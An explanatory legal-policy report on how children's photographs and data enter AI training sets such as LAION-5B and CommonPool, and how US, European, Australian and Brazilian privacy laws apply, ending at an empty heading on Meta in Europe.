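# Children's Images, Voices and Behaviour in AI Training Data, and Whether Current Law Covers Them

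## How children's data reaches AI models, and what the law asks

AI developers use training data, which includes text, images, audio and other records, to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Some of this data comes from children or is about them. Parents post photographs of their children, and children post things themselves and talk to toys, speakers and chatbots whose makers may keep the recordings. The two best-known privacy laws with rules for children, an American law from 1998 and a European one from 2016, predate commercial image generators and chatbots trained on billions of web pages. The laws differ in almost every relevant respect, including age. Although a child is ordinarily anyone under 18, the American law covers only children under 13.

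### From a family blog to a model

A mother who keeps a public blog for relatives abroad might post a photo of her daughter blowing out candles. Perhaps thirty people will ever look at the page. In the field for alt-text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors, she might type "Nora's fifth birthday at Grandma's".

Crawlers are programs that go from page to page on the web, copying what they find. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has run one since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) puts recent snapshots at around 3 billion pages each. A site owner can post a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl honours it, but the file has no legal force, and few family bloggers will have heard of it.

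A snapshot needs sorting before it is much use for training an image model. Schuhmann and colleagues did this for LAION, a German non-profit that makes open datasets. They searched the archive's metadata for image tags with alt-text, which gave them a web address and a caption for each picture. About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures from the original sites. The team discarded captions of fewer than five characters and images under 5 kilobytes. They scored how closely the remaining pictures and captions matched using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns each picture and caption into two lists of numbers and compares them. They then dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26. That removed about 90 per cent of an original 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs.

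A descriptive caption probably helps a photograph pass this step, because the score measures how well the words fit the picture. "Nora's fifth birthday" fits a picture of a cake with candles better than "IMG_2043" does. The score does not measure whether Nora or her mother would mind the photograph being used.

LAION then released a table without the images. Each row holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions and CLIP score, along with the output of automatic detectors for watermarks and sexual content. To get the images, each new user runs a script that downloads them again from the original websites. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in CommonPool, a later dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and reports an audit that found children's names and faces in it.

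Suppose the mother takes the post down after two years. The link stops working, and anyone who runs the script after that gets an error instead of the picture. The caption, with Nora's name and age, stays in the table, and copies of the picture remain on the disks of everyone who downloaded the dataset earlier.

The last step is training a model on the data. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly over a very large number of examples, and a single birthday photograph will normally leave no identifiable copy. But Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion a caption from its training data and got back an image almost identical to the original.

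Nora's mother has an account with the blogging company. Most of the legal difficulty arises because neither she nor Nora has ever dealt with Common Crawl, LAION or the developer, and probably no one at those organisations has looked at the picture.

### Scraping, posts and recordings

Nora's photograph was collected by scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. A company that runs a social network doesn't need to scrape its users' posts, because they are already on its own servers. It also has facts that a scraper seldom has, such as the age the user gave at sign-up and the audience they chose for each post. But those facts describe the person who posted. A six-year-old in her father's holiday pictures has no account, and the company may have no record of her age.

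The remaining route is a child's own use of a service. A child asks a smart speaker a question, types a secret to a chatbot, or plays a game that logs each move, and the company keeps the record. The information goes directly from the child to the company, often from a bedroom, without anyone publishing it, and it may be something the child would not post anywhere.

The stage of training partly determines which of these sources a model uses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes two stages for ChatGPT's early models. In pre-training, OpenAI's computers broke a vast amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers, and the model practised predicting the next token until it learned the general patterns of language. Nearly all of that text came from the public web, and the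 rest came from licensed sources such as media outlets. Fine-tuning came next and used much less data. OpenAI used a subset of users' conversations with ChatGPT, along with material from human trainers, to improve the model at particular tasks such as translation or conversation.

Scraped material goes mainly into pre-training, and what people type into a chatbot goes mainly into fine-tuning. Speech recordings can also be used to improve the voice service that captured them. Social media posts can be used at either stage. There are enough of them for pre-training, and Schuhmann and colleagues list Instagram-1B among the large internal datasets that industry labs have built to pre-train image models.

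The training stage also affects how a company could exclude children's data. A developer choosing conversations for fine-tuning can leave out accounts it knows belong to children. It can't do this when pre-training on a web scrape, because the scraped pages don't come with user accounts to filter by.

### Four questions for any privacy law

Whether a privacy law covers children's data in AI training depends on what ages the law protects, whom the company collected the information from, whether public material is exempt, and what permission or other legal ground the company needs.

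The American law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), concerns only children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies it through a detailed rule. The European Union's law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), is a general privacy law with a few provisions about children.

#### Age

COPPA, in the U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection* chapter, defines a child as an individual under 13. FTC staff say in their published answers to common questions that Congress chose that age because younger children are especially vulnerable to marketers and may not understand the privacy issues. COPPA therefore does not protect a 14-year-old who tells a chatbot about an eating disorder.

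The GDPR protects people of every age and does not define "child". Its two age limits, 16 and 13, apply only to a narrow rule about consent.

#### From whom the information came

COPPA does not cover a picture of a child that somebody else posts, such as Nora's photograph. Although headings in the statute mention information "from and about children", the prohibition itself only forbids certain operators to collect personal information "from a child" in breach of the FTC's rule. The current text of that rule, in the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, counts photographs, video and audio with a child's image or voice as personal information. But it defines "collection" as gathering that information from a child, for instance by prompting the child to submit it, letting the child publish it, or tracking the child online.

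According to FTC staff guidance, which does not bind the Commission, COPPA does not apply to information about children that a company collects from parents or other adults. A parent, grandparent, teacher or coach does not trigger COPPA by uploading a child's photograph to a general-audience site.

COPPA would fit the scraper's copying badly even if Nora had posted the picture herself at the age of ten. In fact, the crawler took it from a website where an adult had put it. The statute defines an operator as someone who runs a commercial website or online service and collects information from or about that service's own users or visitors. The service must also be directed to children, or the operator must have actual knowledge that it is collecting from a child. The rule does extend to a company that knowingly collects directly from the users of somebody else's children's site, as an advertising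 network with code on the page might, but a crawler copies finished pages rather than collecting directly from users. COPPA also generally excludes non-profits, so it normally wouldn't cover Common Crawl or LAION even if its other conditions were met.

This is an interpretation of the wording, and the rule's use of "by any means" with "collection" gives a lawyer a little room to argue against it where children posted the material themselves. Hong and colleagues could not determine whether the children's information they found had come from children or was only about them. They add that an automated scraper can't determine this either.

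Small changes in the facts can change whether COPPA applies. If Nora's mother uploads the same photograph to a site aimed primarily at children, the operator must assume that the uploader is a child, and must either get a parent's consent or remove the image before posting it. If a nine-year-old uploads her own picture to a general-audience site and gives no hint of her age, the operator has no duty under COPPA, which does not require such a site to ask how old its users are. If she mentions her age in a forum, whether COPPA applies may depend on whether a responsible employee saw the post or a parent wrote to the operator. This test is awkward to apply when a company's software feeds posts into a training set without any employee reading them. If she talks to an internet-connected toy made for children, the law generally applies in full.

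None of these distinctions decides whether the GDPR applies. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, regardless of who supplied it. A photograph captioned "Nora's fifth birthday" is clearly personal data. The regulation exempts an individual's purely personal or household activities, which may or may not include posting on a public blog. Either way, the exemption covers only the individual's own activity, so a company that copies the picture to train a model cannot rely on it.

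The GDPR has a territorial limit. It binds organisations that process data in the context of an establishment in the Union, and organisations based elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Hong and colleagues think web crawling could count as monitoring. That is arguable, and a developer with no European office or customers would contest it.

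#### Public material

The GDPR does not exempt information just because it is visible online, though people often assume it does. Its provision on information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves only relaxes the special ban on using sensitive categories such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and it wouldn't cover a fact about Nora that her mother published.

Article 9 of the GDPR, which lists the sensitive categories, does not include children's data, although Hong and colleagues include it at one point in their summary of the article. An ordinary photograph is not automatically biometric data either. The GDPR uses that term for data, such as a face template, that results from technical processing and allows or confirms a person's unique identification. If the caption gave Nora's diagnosis, the sensitive-data rules would apply because of the diagnosis.

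Several other laws do exempt "publicly available information", and each defines it. California's consumer privacy law, as Hong and colleagues describe it, excludes information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe the consumer lawfully made public, along with information from widely distributed media. Nora would be the consumer here, but her mother posted the information. Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping can never meet the standard, because the software doesn't assess who posted something or for what audience. A developer would answer that a blog without a password is public because anyone can read it. The wording somewhat favours Hong and colleagues, since it requires a reasonable basis to believe that a particular person made the information public.

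Their argument about Oregon is weaker. A company there needs consent to use the data of a child it knows is under 13, and they conclude that it still needs consent when the data has been posted publicly. But Oregon's law excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal data, so the consent rule applies to a photograph only once the photograph has been shown to fall outside that exemption. In Canada, too, the legal meaning of "publicly available" is narrower than the ordinary one, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts distinguish it from "publicly accessible".

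Even without an exemption for public information, COPPA does not cover a photograph scraped from a family blog, because of who supplied the photograph and who copied it. The rule lists letting a child make personal information public as an example of collection.

#### Permission or another ground

Where COPPA applies, the operator must obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's information, with limited exceptions. It must tell the parent what it will do with the information and make a reasonable effort to ensure that the person consenting is the parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment that notifies the account holder, a call to trained staff and a check of an identity document. Amendments described in Akin's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025) also require separate parental consent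 for disclosing a child's information to others for AI training. The general compliance date for these amendments was April 2026.

The GDPR works differently, and people often misdescribe it as requiring a parent's consent for any use of a young child's data. An organisation needs one of six grounds:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
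- a task in the public interest
- legitimate interests

Companies that scrape data have no contact with the people concerned, so they can hardly rely on consent. The legal ground that usually remains is legitimate interests, which has three conditions. The company or a third party must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests or fundamental rights must not override it, "in particular where the data subject is a child". That last phrase gives a child's interests extra weight without forbidding the processing, and regulators and courts decide how much.

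The age limits apply only when a company relies on consent for an online service offered directly to a child. A parent must then give or authorise consent for anyone under 16, or under a lower age set by a member state, which can't be below 13. The rule doesn't apply to a developer that relies on legitimate interests to train on Nora's photograph, so the developer doesn't have to ask her mother.

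The company must also use data only in ways compatible with the purpose it was first collected for, unless consent or a specific law covers the new use. This limit matters a good deal for a platform whose users posted to reach their friends. The company must hold no more data than the purpose requires, and it must inform people whose data it obtained from other sources. Hong and colleagues note that a public notice can suffice if telling each person would take disproportionate effort. Nora's mother could then object only if she came across the notice and suspected that it concerned her.

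The law with the firm consent rule generally does not apply to a scraped family photograph, and the law that does apply can allow the use without consent. The result can differ when the data is collected in other ways or for other purposes. LAION-5B and ChatGPT's training text, which Canadian privacy regulators have investigated, both involve scraping. Meta's plans for its users' public posts in Brazil and the European Union involve a platform using its own users' data. With Amazon's Alexa and with chatbots, the data comes from children speaking to the product. In a research project that recorded a toddler's life through a head-mounted camera, the parents agreed, but the child was too young to be asked.

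## LAION-5B: children's photographs in a scraped dataset

If Nora's photograph passed the caption and matching tests, its link and caption became one of the 5.85 billion rows in LAION-5B. LAION released the dataset for research in 2022, and its makers advised against using it in deployed products without careful study of how the resulting models behaved. Companies used it in products anyway, and Hong and colleagues report that the developers of three popular image generators, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, disclosed training on subsets of it.

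### What Human Rights Watch found

The table was open, so outsiders could look through it. In 2024 Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning organisation, reported finding links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children from at least ten states. Its second announcement, *Australia*, reported 190 photographs of children from every Australian state and territory. These showed events ranging from births to high-school parties, and one showed a child blowing out birthday candles, much like Nora.

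Many of the children were easy to identify because their names appeared in the caption or the image's web address. One Brazilian picture shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the information embedded in the file give both girls' names and the hospital's precise location. An Australian picture shows two boys aged three and four in front of a mural, and its caption gives their full names, their ages and their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could find no other information about the boys online.

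Families had posted some of the pictures on personal blogs and photo-sharing sites. Schools and photographers hired by parents had uploaded others. Many did not appear in an ordinary web search, and some were missing even from the public versions of the sites they came from. One image came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results.

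For each country, Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001 per cent of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 image-caption pairs. The 170 photographs it found of identifiable Brazilian children are a minimum, and they can't be scaled up to estimate the total because Human Rights Watch did not explain how it chose the pairs. Someone looking for Brazilian children would sensibly start with promising entries, such as those with Portuguese captions, and would find far more than in a random sample. Applying a rate of 170 in 5,850 to the whole dataset would give 170 million such photographs, which is plainly wrong for a country of a little over 200 million people. Human Rights Watch calls its count a likely "significant undercount", which is almost certainly right, but the size of the undercount can't be estimated from its search.

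### LAION's reply

LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also offered advice for families and disputed a technical claim.

In the Brazilian announcement, Human Rights Watch reported that LAION had said children and their guardians were responsible for removing the pictures from the internet. On 3 July, Human Rights Watch issued a correction to the Australian announcement that added LAION's own words, which were milder. LAION urged the campaigners to contact families and "encourage removing the content from public domains, which will help prevent its recirculation".

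Taking a picture down keeps it from anyone who runs the download script later, but the family first has to know that it is in the dataset. LAION's makers had pointed people to an online tool for finding their own pictures, but the website no longer worked by 2025, although a technically skilled parent could still run the code at home. The parents of the boys in Perth might have had to ask somebody else to delete the photograph. There may also be other copies. Hong and colleagues traced a document with a US social security number to a social media account in its owner's name, but the crawler had found it on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept it from later downloaders.

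LAION denied that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. Human Rights Watch disagreed, saying that such models can produce identical copies of their training data.

Experiments published in 2023 had largely answered this. Nicolas Carlini and colleagues, whose work Hong and colleagues cite, extracted more than a thousand training images from several diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step. When prompted with captions from the training data, both Stable Diffusion and Imagen produced near-copies of training images. An attacker would need those captions, which LAION's public table supplies. Other researchers then recovered training images from Stable Diffusion without the captions by first fine-tuning the model.

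LAION was wrong if it meant that such copying cannot happen, but it was probably right about most individual pictures. A thousand images is a tiny fraction of the images these models trained on. A model is most likely to memorise a picture that appears many times in its training data, and a photograph from one family's blog may have appeared only once. Nobody can quantify the risk to Nora's picture, but it is low. The experiments tested generators from 2022 and 2023, so they are good evidence about the models LAION was defending but weaker evidence about later ones.

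Human Rights Watch also argues that training on real children is what lets AI tools produce convincing images of children, even if the tools don't copy any training photograph. At least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne had reported that someone used AI to make sexually explicit fakes of them from their social media photographs. The argument is plausible for the training data as a whole, although Human Rights Watch did not identify the tools used in those cases. Any one photograph contributes very little, and the person making the fake supplies the victim's face, so removing a girl's picture from the dataset would not protect her from such fakes.

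### What removing the links changed

LAION had taken LAION-5B offline in December 2023, before either announcement, because the Stanford Internet Observatory had found known images of child sexual abuse in it. In August 2024, LAION released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to abuse images that researchers had detected. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the family photographs it had reported were also gone from the new release. Its *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* counts 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, whereas the earlier figures count photographs.

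Anyone who downloads Re-LAION-5B will not get those children's pictures from it. The new release doesn't change copies of the old version that people already have, or models that developers trained on it. The removal also doesn't affect other datasets built from the same web archive, so a family would have to approach the makers of each one separately.

LAION removed the family photographs that Human Rights Watch had identified, but Human Rights Watch had examined less than a millionth of the dataset. It could do so only because LAION publishes its data. Companies that build private datasets from the same web pages face no such inspection, so developers worried about their reputation have a reason to keep their training data secret.

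### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool came out in April 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. Its curators took the 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, and acknowledge that the dataset overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than two million times.

Hong and colleagues used a random sample, so they could make estimates that Human Rights Watch could not. In April 2025 they downloaded 12.8 million pairs, one in every thousand, which let them multiply a count from the sample by a thousand and calculate a margin of error. About a fifth of the links had failed by then.

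Hong and colleagues looked for children in several ways, including searching the captions for words such as "child". That search found birth certificates, a passport, and a photograph of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Pictures like these often came from news articles or blogs, and the researchers think parents may well have agreed to their use there.

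The researchers also checked images by source. About 13,000 came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as safe for kids, but these mostly showed toys and cartoons. Another 315 came from sites in COPPA's safe harbor programmes, in which industry bodies certify that their members comply with the law. The researchers went through all 315 by hand and found a child's face in 14 and a name in 14. From the 315, they estimate that the full dataset has between 272,000 and 358,000 images from such sites. That estimate counts every image from those sites, and most of the ones they checked showed no child.

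These searches were unlikely to find Nora's picture, which was on an ordinary blog. The researchers' test of CommonPool's face blurring is more relevant to pictures like hers.

CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, using boxes that a program called SCRFD draws around them. Users can turn this off, and the boxes then make it easier to cut the faces out. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The researchers checked these images themselves and saw real people in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. At that rate, the whole dataset would contain between 102 and 117 million images of people whose faces the script failed to blur.

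Of those 854 images, 48 unambiguously showed a child under 13. The same arithmetic scales that up to about 6 million images, with a statistical range of roughly 4.5 to 8 million, though Hong and colleagues didn't make this estimate themselves. The true number of children's pictures in CommonPool must be much higher, since this figure leaves out teenagers, children who might have been older than 12, and every child whose face SCRFD did find.

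Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, or about 20 by 20, and many would be hard to recognise. Rekognition's age estimates were also lower, on average, for the missed faces than for those SCRFD detected. The researchers warn that these estimates are unreliable, but if the difference is real, the blurring protects children somewhat less well than adults.

Blurring a face also leaves the caption unchanged, so a blurred picture of Nora would still have her name and age beside it. Some image files contain a location too. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a field for GPS data, and when the researchers checked 5,000 of these, 28.6 per cent contained exact coordinates. This suggests that tens of millions of pictures in the full dataset record where they were taken, which for family photographs will often be at home.

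In tests by CommonPool's curators, models trained on images with blurred faces scored about as well as models trained on clear ones. A developer building a general image model would therefore lose little performance by blurring every face a detector can find, but this would protect children only partly.

### When a photograph is "publicly available"

European law treats pictures like these as personal data regardless of where a crawler found them. In the United States, whether the law covers them depends largely on the exemption for publicly available information in state privacy laws.

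California's exemption covers government records, information that the consumer made public, information from widely distributed media, and information from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it without restricting it to a specific audience. Oregon's definition is broadly similar.

A 16-year-old who posts a picture of herself on an open account has probably made it public. Hong and colleagues go a little too far in saying that indiscriminate scraping can never meet the "reasonable basis" test, since a business could reasonably believe that posts on a site with no privacy settings are meant for everybody.

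The exemption for widely distributed media seems to apply straightforwardly to newspaper photographs, and Hong and colleagues accept that it covers traditional journalism. It applies even to sensitive details. The photograph of the unconscious child in the hospital bed, probably the most intrusive in the audit, may therefore be among the least protected because it came from a news article.

A picture that somebody else posted, such as Nora's, is harder to classify. The provision on other people's disclosures seems to be written for consumers who chose to share something, such as a teenager who sends a friend a selfie, which the friend then posts. It is odd to say that a five-year-old disclosed her face to her mother. A developer could argue instead that a parent publishes on a young child's behalf. That argument has some force for a family blog, but would have less for the preschool in Perth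 if it were in California. The unlisted video is hard to classify for a different reason, because its creator hid it from search but let anyone with the link watch.

Nora's family would gain only a little if the exemption did not apply. California's law covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it probably wouldn't cover LAION or most university researchers. Businesses it does cover generally don't need consent to collect ordinary personal information. The family could ask a large developer what it holds and request deletion, but that would help only if they learned that it had the picture and the developer could find it among billions. The law does require opt-in consent before a business sells the data of someone under 16, and a parent must give it if the child is under 13, but training a model on a photograph is not obviously a sale.

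### Should the exemption cover scraping?

The first argument for a broad exemption is free speech. People in the United States may generally repeat what they lawfully find in public, and the Supreme Court held in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) that creating and sharing information counts as speech. A law that required the consent of everyone named on a public web page for any use of that page would invite a constitutional challenge.

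Search engines copy the same pages as Common Crawl, also regardless of who is in the pictures, and most people want them to. If automated copying can never satisfy the "reasonable basis" test, it is hard to see how a search engine could.

Researchers depend on scraped material too. To find out whether CommonPool contained children's passports, Hong and colleagues had to download millions of pictures without anyone's consent. Their university's ethics board did not consider the work human subjects research because the data came from the web. The researchers still took precautions, such as keeping the images on a secure server and changing details in the published examples. A strict rule on scraped images could have stopped the audit.

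Hong and colleagues draw on privacy scholarship which holds that people's expectations about how their information will be used depend on the setting in which they shared it. A picture on a little-read blog is protected in practice by being hard to find, and collecting it into a dataset with billions of others removes that protection. They also point out that people uploaded many of these images years before image generators existed and could not have had this use in mind.

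The comparison with search engines is also fairly weak. A search engine generally links to the original page, and usually drops the page from its results eventually if it is deleted. LAION-5B kept the caption after the page was gone, and a trained model doesn't link users to the original page.

Hong and colleagues have drafted a replacement definition for state legislatures. It would count data gathered by large-scale scraping as publicly available only if the business could show that the person knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse and that the website's terms permitted scraping. Children's data would never count as publicly available. The draft makes no separate exception for search engines or research, so the objections above apply to it. It would also require scrapers to recognise which pictures show children, which is a filtering problem.

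Another clause in the draft looks more workable. It would let a business use public data only for purposes compatible with the setting in which people disclosed it, and would not treat model training as compatible by default. A search engine could keep indexing Nora's mother's blog, but a developer would have to justify training on it. The free-speech objection would remain, but the rule would restrict the use that families object to without restricting the copying itself.

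### Illinois and scans of the face

Even when a photograph is public, California's exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. Illinois has an older and stricter law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Yew and Xiang (2022) describe it as the only American biometric privacy law that lets individuals sue when their biometric data is used without their consent. The Act's definition of a biometric identifier includes a "scan of face geometry".

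The statute does not treat a photograph as a biometric identifier, so plaintiffs have to show that a company derived biometric data from it. According to *Untag Me*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, plaintiffs usually claim that companies such as Facebook, Google and Shutterfly scanned a photograph, extracted the geometry of the face, made a faceprint from it and used that for comparison, all without consent.

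Little in how LAION-5B was made matches that description. LAION used CLIP only to match pictures with captions, not to measure anyone's face. CommonPool comes closer because its privacy tool uses SCRFD to look for faces in every picture before blurring them, but SCRFD only marks where a face is. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) discusses Zellmer v. Meta, in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim because Meta could not have used its scan of the plaintiff's face to identify him. On that reasoning, marking where a face is does not meet the description.

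Training an image generator is a less clear case. Hong and colleagues, writing about biometric data in general, argue that large image models may amount to face recognition tools because they can recognise or generate celebrities from their training data without being designed to. This is a fair point about film stars, whose faces appear in the data repeatedly, but it is much harder to make about a child who appears once.

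The closest test in court so far involved Diversity in Faces, a collection of photographs assembled by IBM. In 2020, Illinois residents whose pictures were in it sued several technology companies. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all won without a trial, while the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement. Like a family whose blog a crawler has copied, the plaintiffs had never dealt with any of the defendants. Their claims against Microsoft and Amazon failed mainly because the companies had handled the dataset outside Illinois.

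The law has a practical effect when somebody uses scraped pictures to recognise people. Clearview AI built a face recognition service from photographs it had scraped from social media. According to *Regulating Biometrics*, in May 2020 it cancelled its contracts with every customer in Illinois outside law enforcement, hoping to avoid an injunction and large damages under the Act. Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026) notes that lawsuits under the Act are still increasing, and shops and apps now use face technology for things like trying on make-up. A developer who built a recognition tool from the children's pictures in LAION-5B would face a real legal risk if enough of the work took place in Illinois, but one who trained an ordinary image generator on them probably would not.

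### Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code

In 2024, Human Rights Watch asked the Australian government to use a planned Children's Online Privacy Code to ban scraping children's personal data for use in AI systems.

Australia's Parliament ordered the Children's Online Privacy Code in December 2024 and assigned it to the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The OAIC's progress page, *Children's Online Privacy Code*, gives 10 December 2026 as the deadline for registering the final version, which was still to come in the first days of December. The public draft, OAIC's *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), leaves the start date blank, and National Law Review reported during the consultation that the regulator had not announced one. The draft is not law, and the final text may differ.

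The draft does not ban scraping, but the services it covers could collect information about a child only if doing so was consistent with the child's best interests. With some exceptions, using the information for a new purpose would require both consent and consistency with those interests. Children could consent for themselves from the age of 15. For a younger child, the service would need a parent's consent and would have to take reasonable steps to check that the person was the parent. Consent would last 12 months at most, and a request for consent to "all legitimate uses" would be too broad. A child, or the parent of a child under 15, could also require a service to destroy information about the child, usually within 30 days, with exceptions for matters such as legal proceedings.

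The draft gives a family photo-sharing app as an example of a covered service. If such an app wanted to train an image model on its customers' pictures, it would probably need a parent's specific consent and a reason to think the training was consistent with the child's best interests. The draft has no rule for a company that trains a model while the consent is valid and keeps using it after the consent lapses.

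Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code would almost certainly not cover a foreign scraper. The Privacy Act, under which the regulator makes the Code, covers some foreign companies that do business in Australia, but the Code is narrower. It applies to an organisation only to the extent that it provides a social media, messaging or other online service that children are likely to use or that is mainly concerned with children's activities. MinterEllison's *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Code* repeats the regulator's example of a bank, where the Code would cover a pocket-money app but not a home-loan app. LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion links for machine-learning researchers, is much more like the home-loan app.

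If a foreign company offers Australian teenagers a chatbot or an image generator, children are likely to use the service, so the Code would govern what the company does with the pictures and messages they give it. Whether the Code would also govern the scraped photographs used to train the model depends on whether training counts as part of providing the service. The regulator could argue that the service cannot exist without the model. The company would answer that it collected the photographs before it had any users, and the draft's wording gives that answer considerable support.

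The Code might do more when pictures first go online. If it covers the preschool in Perth, the preschool might need the parents' specific consent before putting two boys' names, ages and faces on its website, and would have to take the page down if they later asked. The operator of a crawler that had already copied the page would have no duty under the Code to delete the copy.

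## Meta's use of public posts: Brazil and the European Union

Suppose Nora's mother had posted the birthday photograph publicly on Facebook instead of on a blog. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would then have it without needing a crawler.

Meta can use its account records to exclude accounts belonging to anyone under 18, and it has said that in the European Union it trains only on adults' public posts. Excluding minors' accounts still leaves many minors in the data. Nora has no account, but her picture is on her mother's, and schools, kindergartens and sports clubs have photographs of other people's children on their pages. Authorities in both Brazil and Europe have had to deal with this.

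### Brazil's order of July 2024

Meta changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could train generative AI on "publicly available" information from its Brazilian users. On 2 July the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop after opening an inspection on its own initiative. This was an emergency order, issued before the ANPD had decided whether Meta had broken the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* covers three decisions in the dispute and reports that Facebook had 102 million active users in Brazil.

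The order applied to all of Meta's products. According to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024), it also covered people who do not use them, including nearly all small children in family photographs. Digital Policy Alert gives the penalty for non-compliance as 50,000 reais a day, about 9,000 US dollars at the time. Meta's revenue in 2023 was about 135 billion dollars, or roughly 9,000 dollars every two seconds, so the suspension probably mattered more to the company than the fine.

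Meta relied on legitimate interests, a legal ground for processing data under both Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, and the GDPR. The ANPD objected that public posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and that the LGPD does not let a company process sensitive data on this ground. It also objected that people who had posted pictures for friends and relatives, often long before the new policy, could not reasonably have expected Meta to train a model on those pictures.

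Meta told European users about the change through emails and app notifications, but Brazilians could learn of it only from the updated policy in Meta's privacy centre. They then had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The ANPD found this especially alarming because the training also affected minors.

### What "best interests" requires

Article 14 of the LGPD requires any processing of a child's data to be in that child's best interests. Accounts of the law differ on whether a parent must also consent. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a parent's "specific and distinguishable consent" as a second condition. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the law does not prohibit companies from relying on legitimate interests for children's data if the processing meets the best-interests standard. Even on the stricter reading, the consent requirement would not cover a 15-year-old.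 The sentence in Article 14 that sets it out mentions children but not adolescents, and Brazilian law treats adolescents as a separate group from the age of 12.

Under the stricter reading, Meta needs a parent's consent to train on Nora's photograph, while under the other it must show that its interests outweigh hers. The ANPD took the second approach with Meta. Under its guidelines, a company should carry out a balancing test and record what it took the child's best interests to be, how it weighed them against its own, and why the processing neither harms the child's rights disproportionately nor creates excessive risk. Meta's new policy did not explain how AI training would benefit children or include measures to reduce the risks to them.

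It is hard to see what Meta could have written. Nora gains nothing noticeable from having her picture among billions of others. Children in Brazil may well benefit from a model that understands Brazilian Portuguese and local customs, but Meta could train one without her picture. Read literally, the standard would rule out nearly all commercial training on children's photographs. The ANPD's guidelines are somewhat looser because they still allow the company's interest to count.

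### The ban that stayed in place

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority refused, because Meta had described safeguards without giving a date for them or any evidence that they were working. It gave the company five more business days to present a plan.

The ANPD was satisfied with the plan and lifted the suspension for adults' data on 30 August. Meta had agreed to notify users by email and in the app at least 30 days before training began, and to make the objection form easier to reach for both users and non-users. It also promised to pseudonymise data during pre-training (replacing names and other direct identifiers) and to guard against attempts to identify people. The ANPD did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify AI training at all, and it continued its inspection.

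The ban on using the data of people under 18 stayed in force. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the exception once as data "from" individuals under 18 and elsewhere as data "concerning" minors. If the ban covers only data from minors' own accounts, Meta can comply by checking users' ages, but if it covers any data about minors, Meta also has to find children like Nora in their parents' posts. The broader reading seems better, because the July order had covered non-users and had expressed concern about children's photographs. But the August decision does not specify how Meta must exclude children's data, or what should happen to any children's data that Meta had used before the suspension.

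In December 2024 the ANPD also barred X, the social network whose posts help to train the chatbot Grok, from using children's data to train AI. X had recently changed its privacy policy to let third parties train their models on its users' data. Human Rights Watch, which had reported in June on Brazilian children's photographs in LAION-5B, counts this among a series of decisions protecting children from AI systems. After two such decisions, keeping children's data out of AI training looks like the ANPD's general position rather than just a response to Meta's poor paperwork.

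Brazil has since passed a children's online safety statute, Law 15.211 of 17 September 2025. It covers digital products and services aimed at children or likely to be used by them, so it must cover Facebook and Instagram. A 2026 ANPD document refers to the statute and two decrees of May 2026, and describes the authority's new powers to make rules, inspect companies and impose penalties. The authority's timetable begins with monitoring whether companies comply.

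The statute mainly concerns children who use a service, so it protects a 14-year-old with an Instagram account more than it protects Nora. The best-interests rule in the older law is still the main protection for a child who appears in somebody else's post.

### How Meta got to start in Europe

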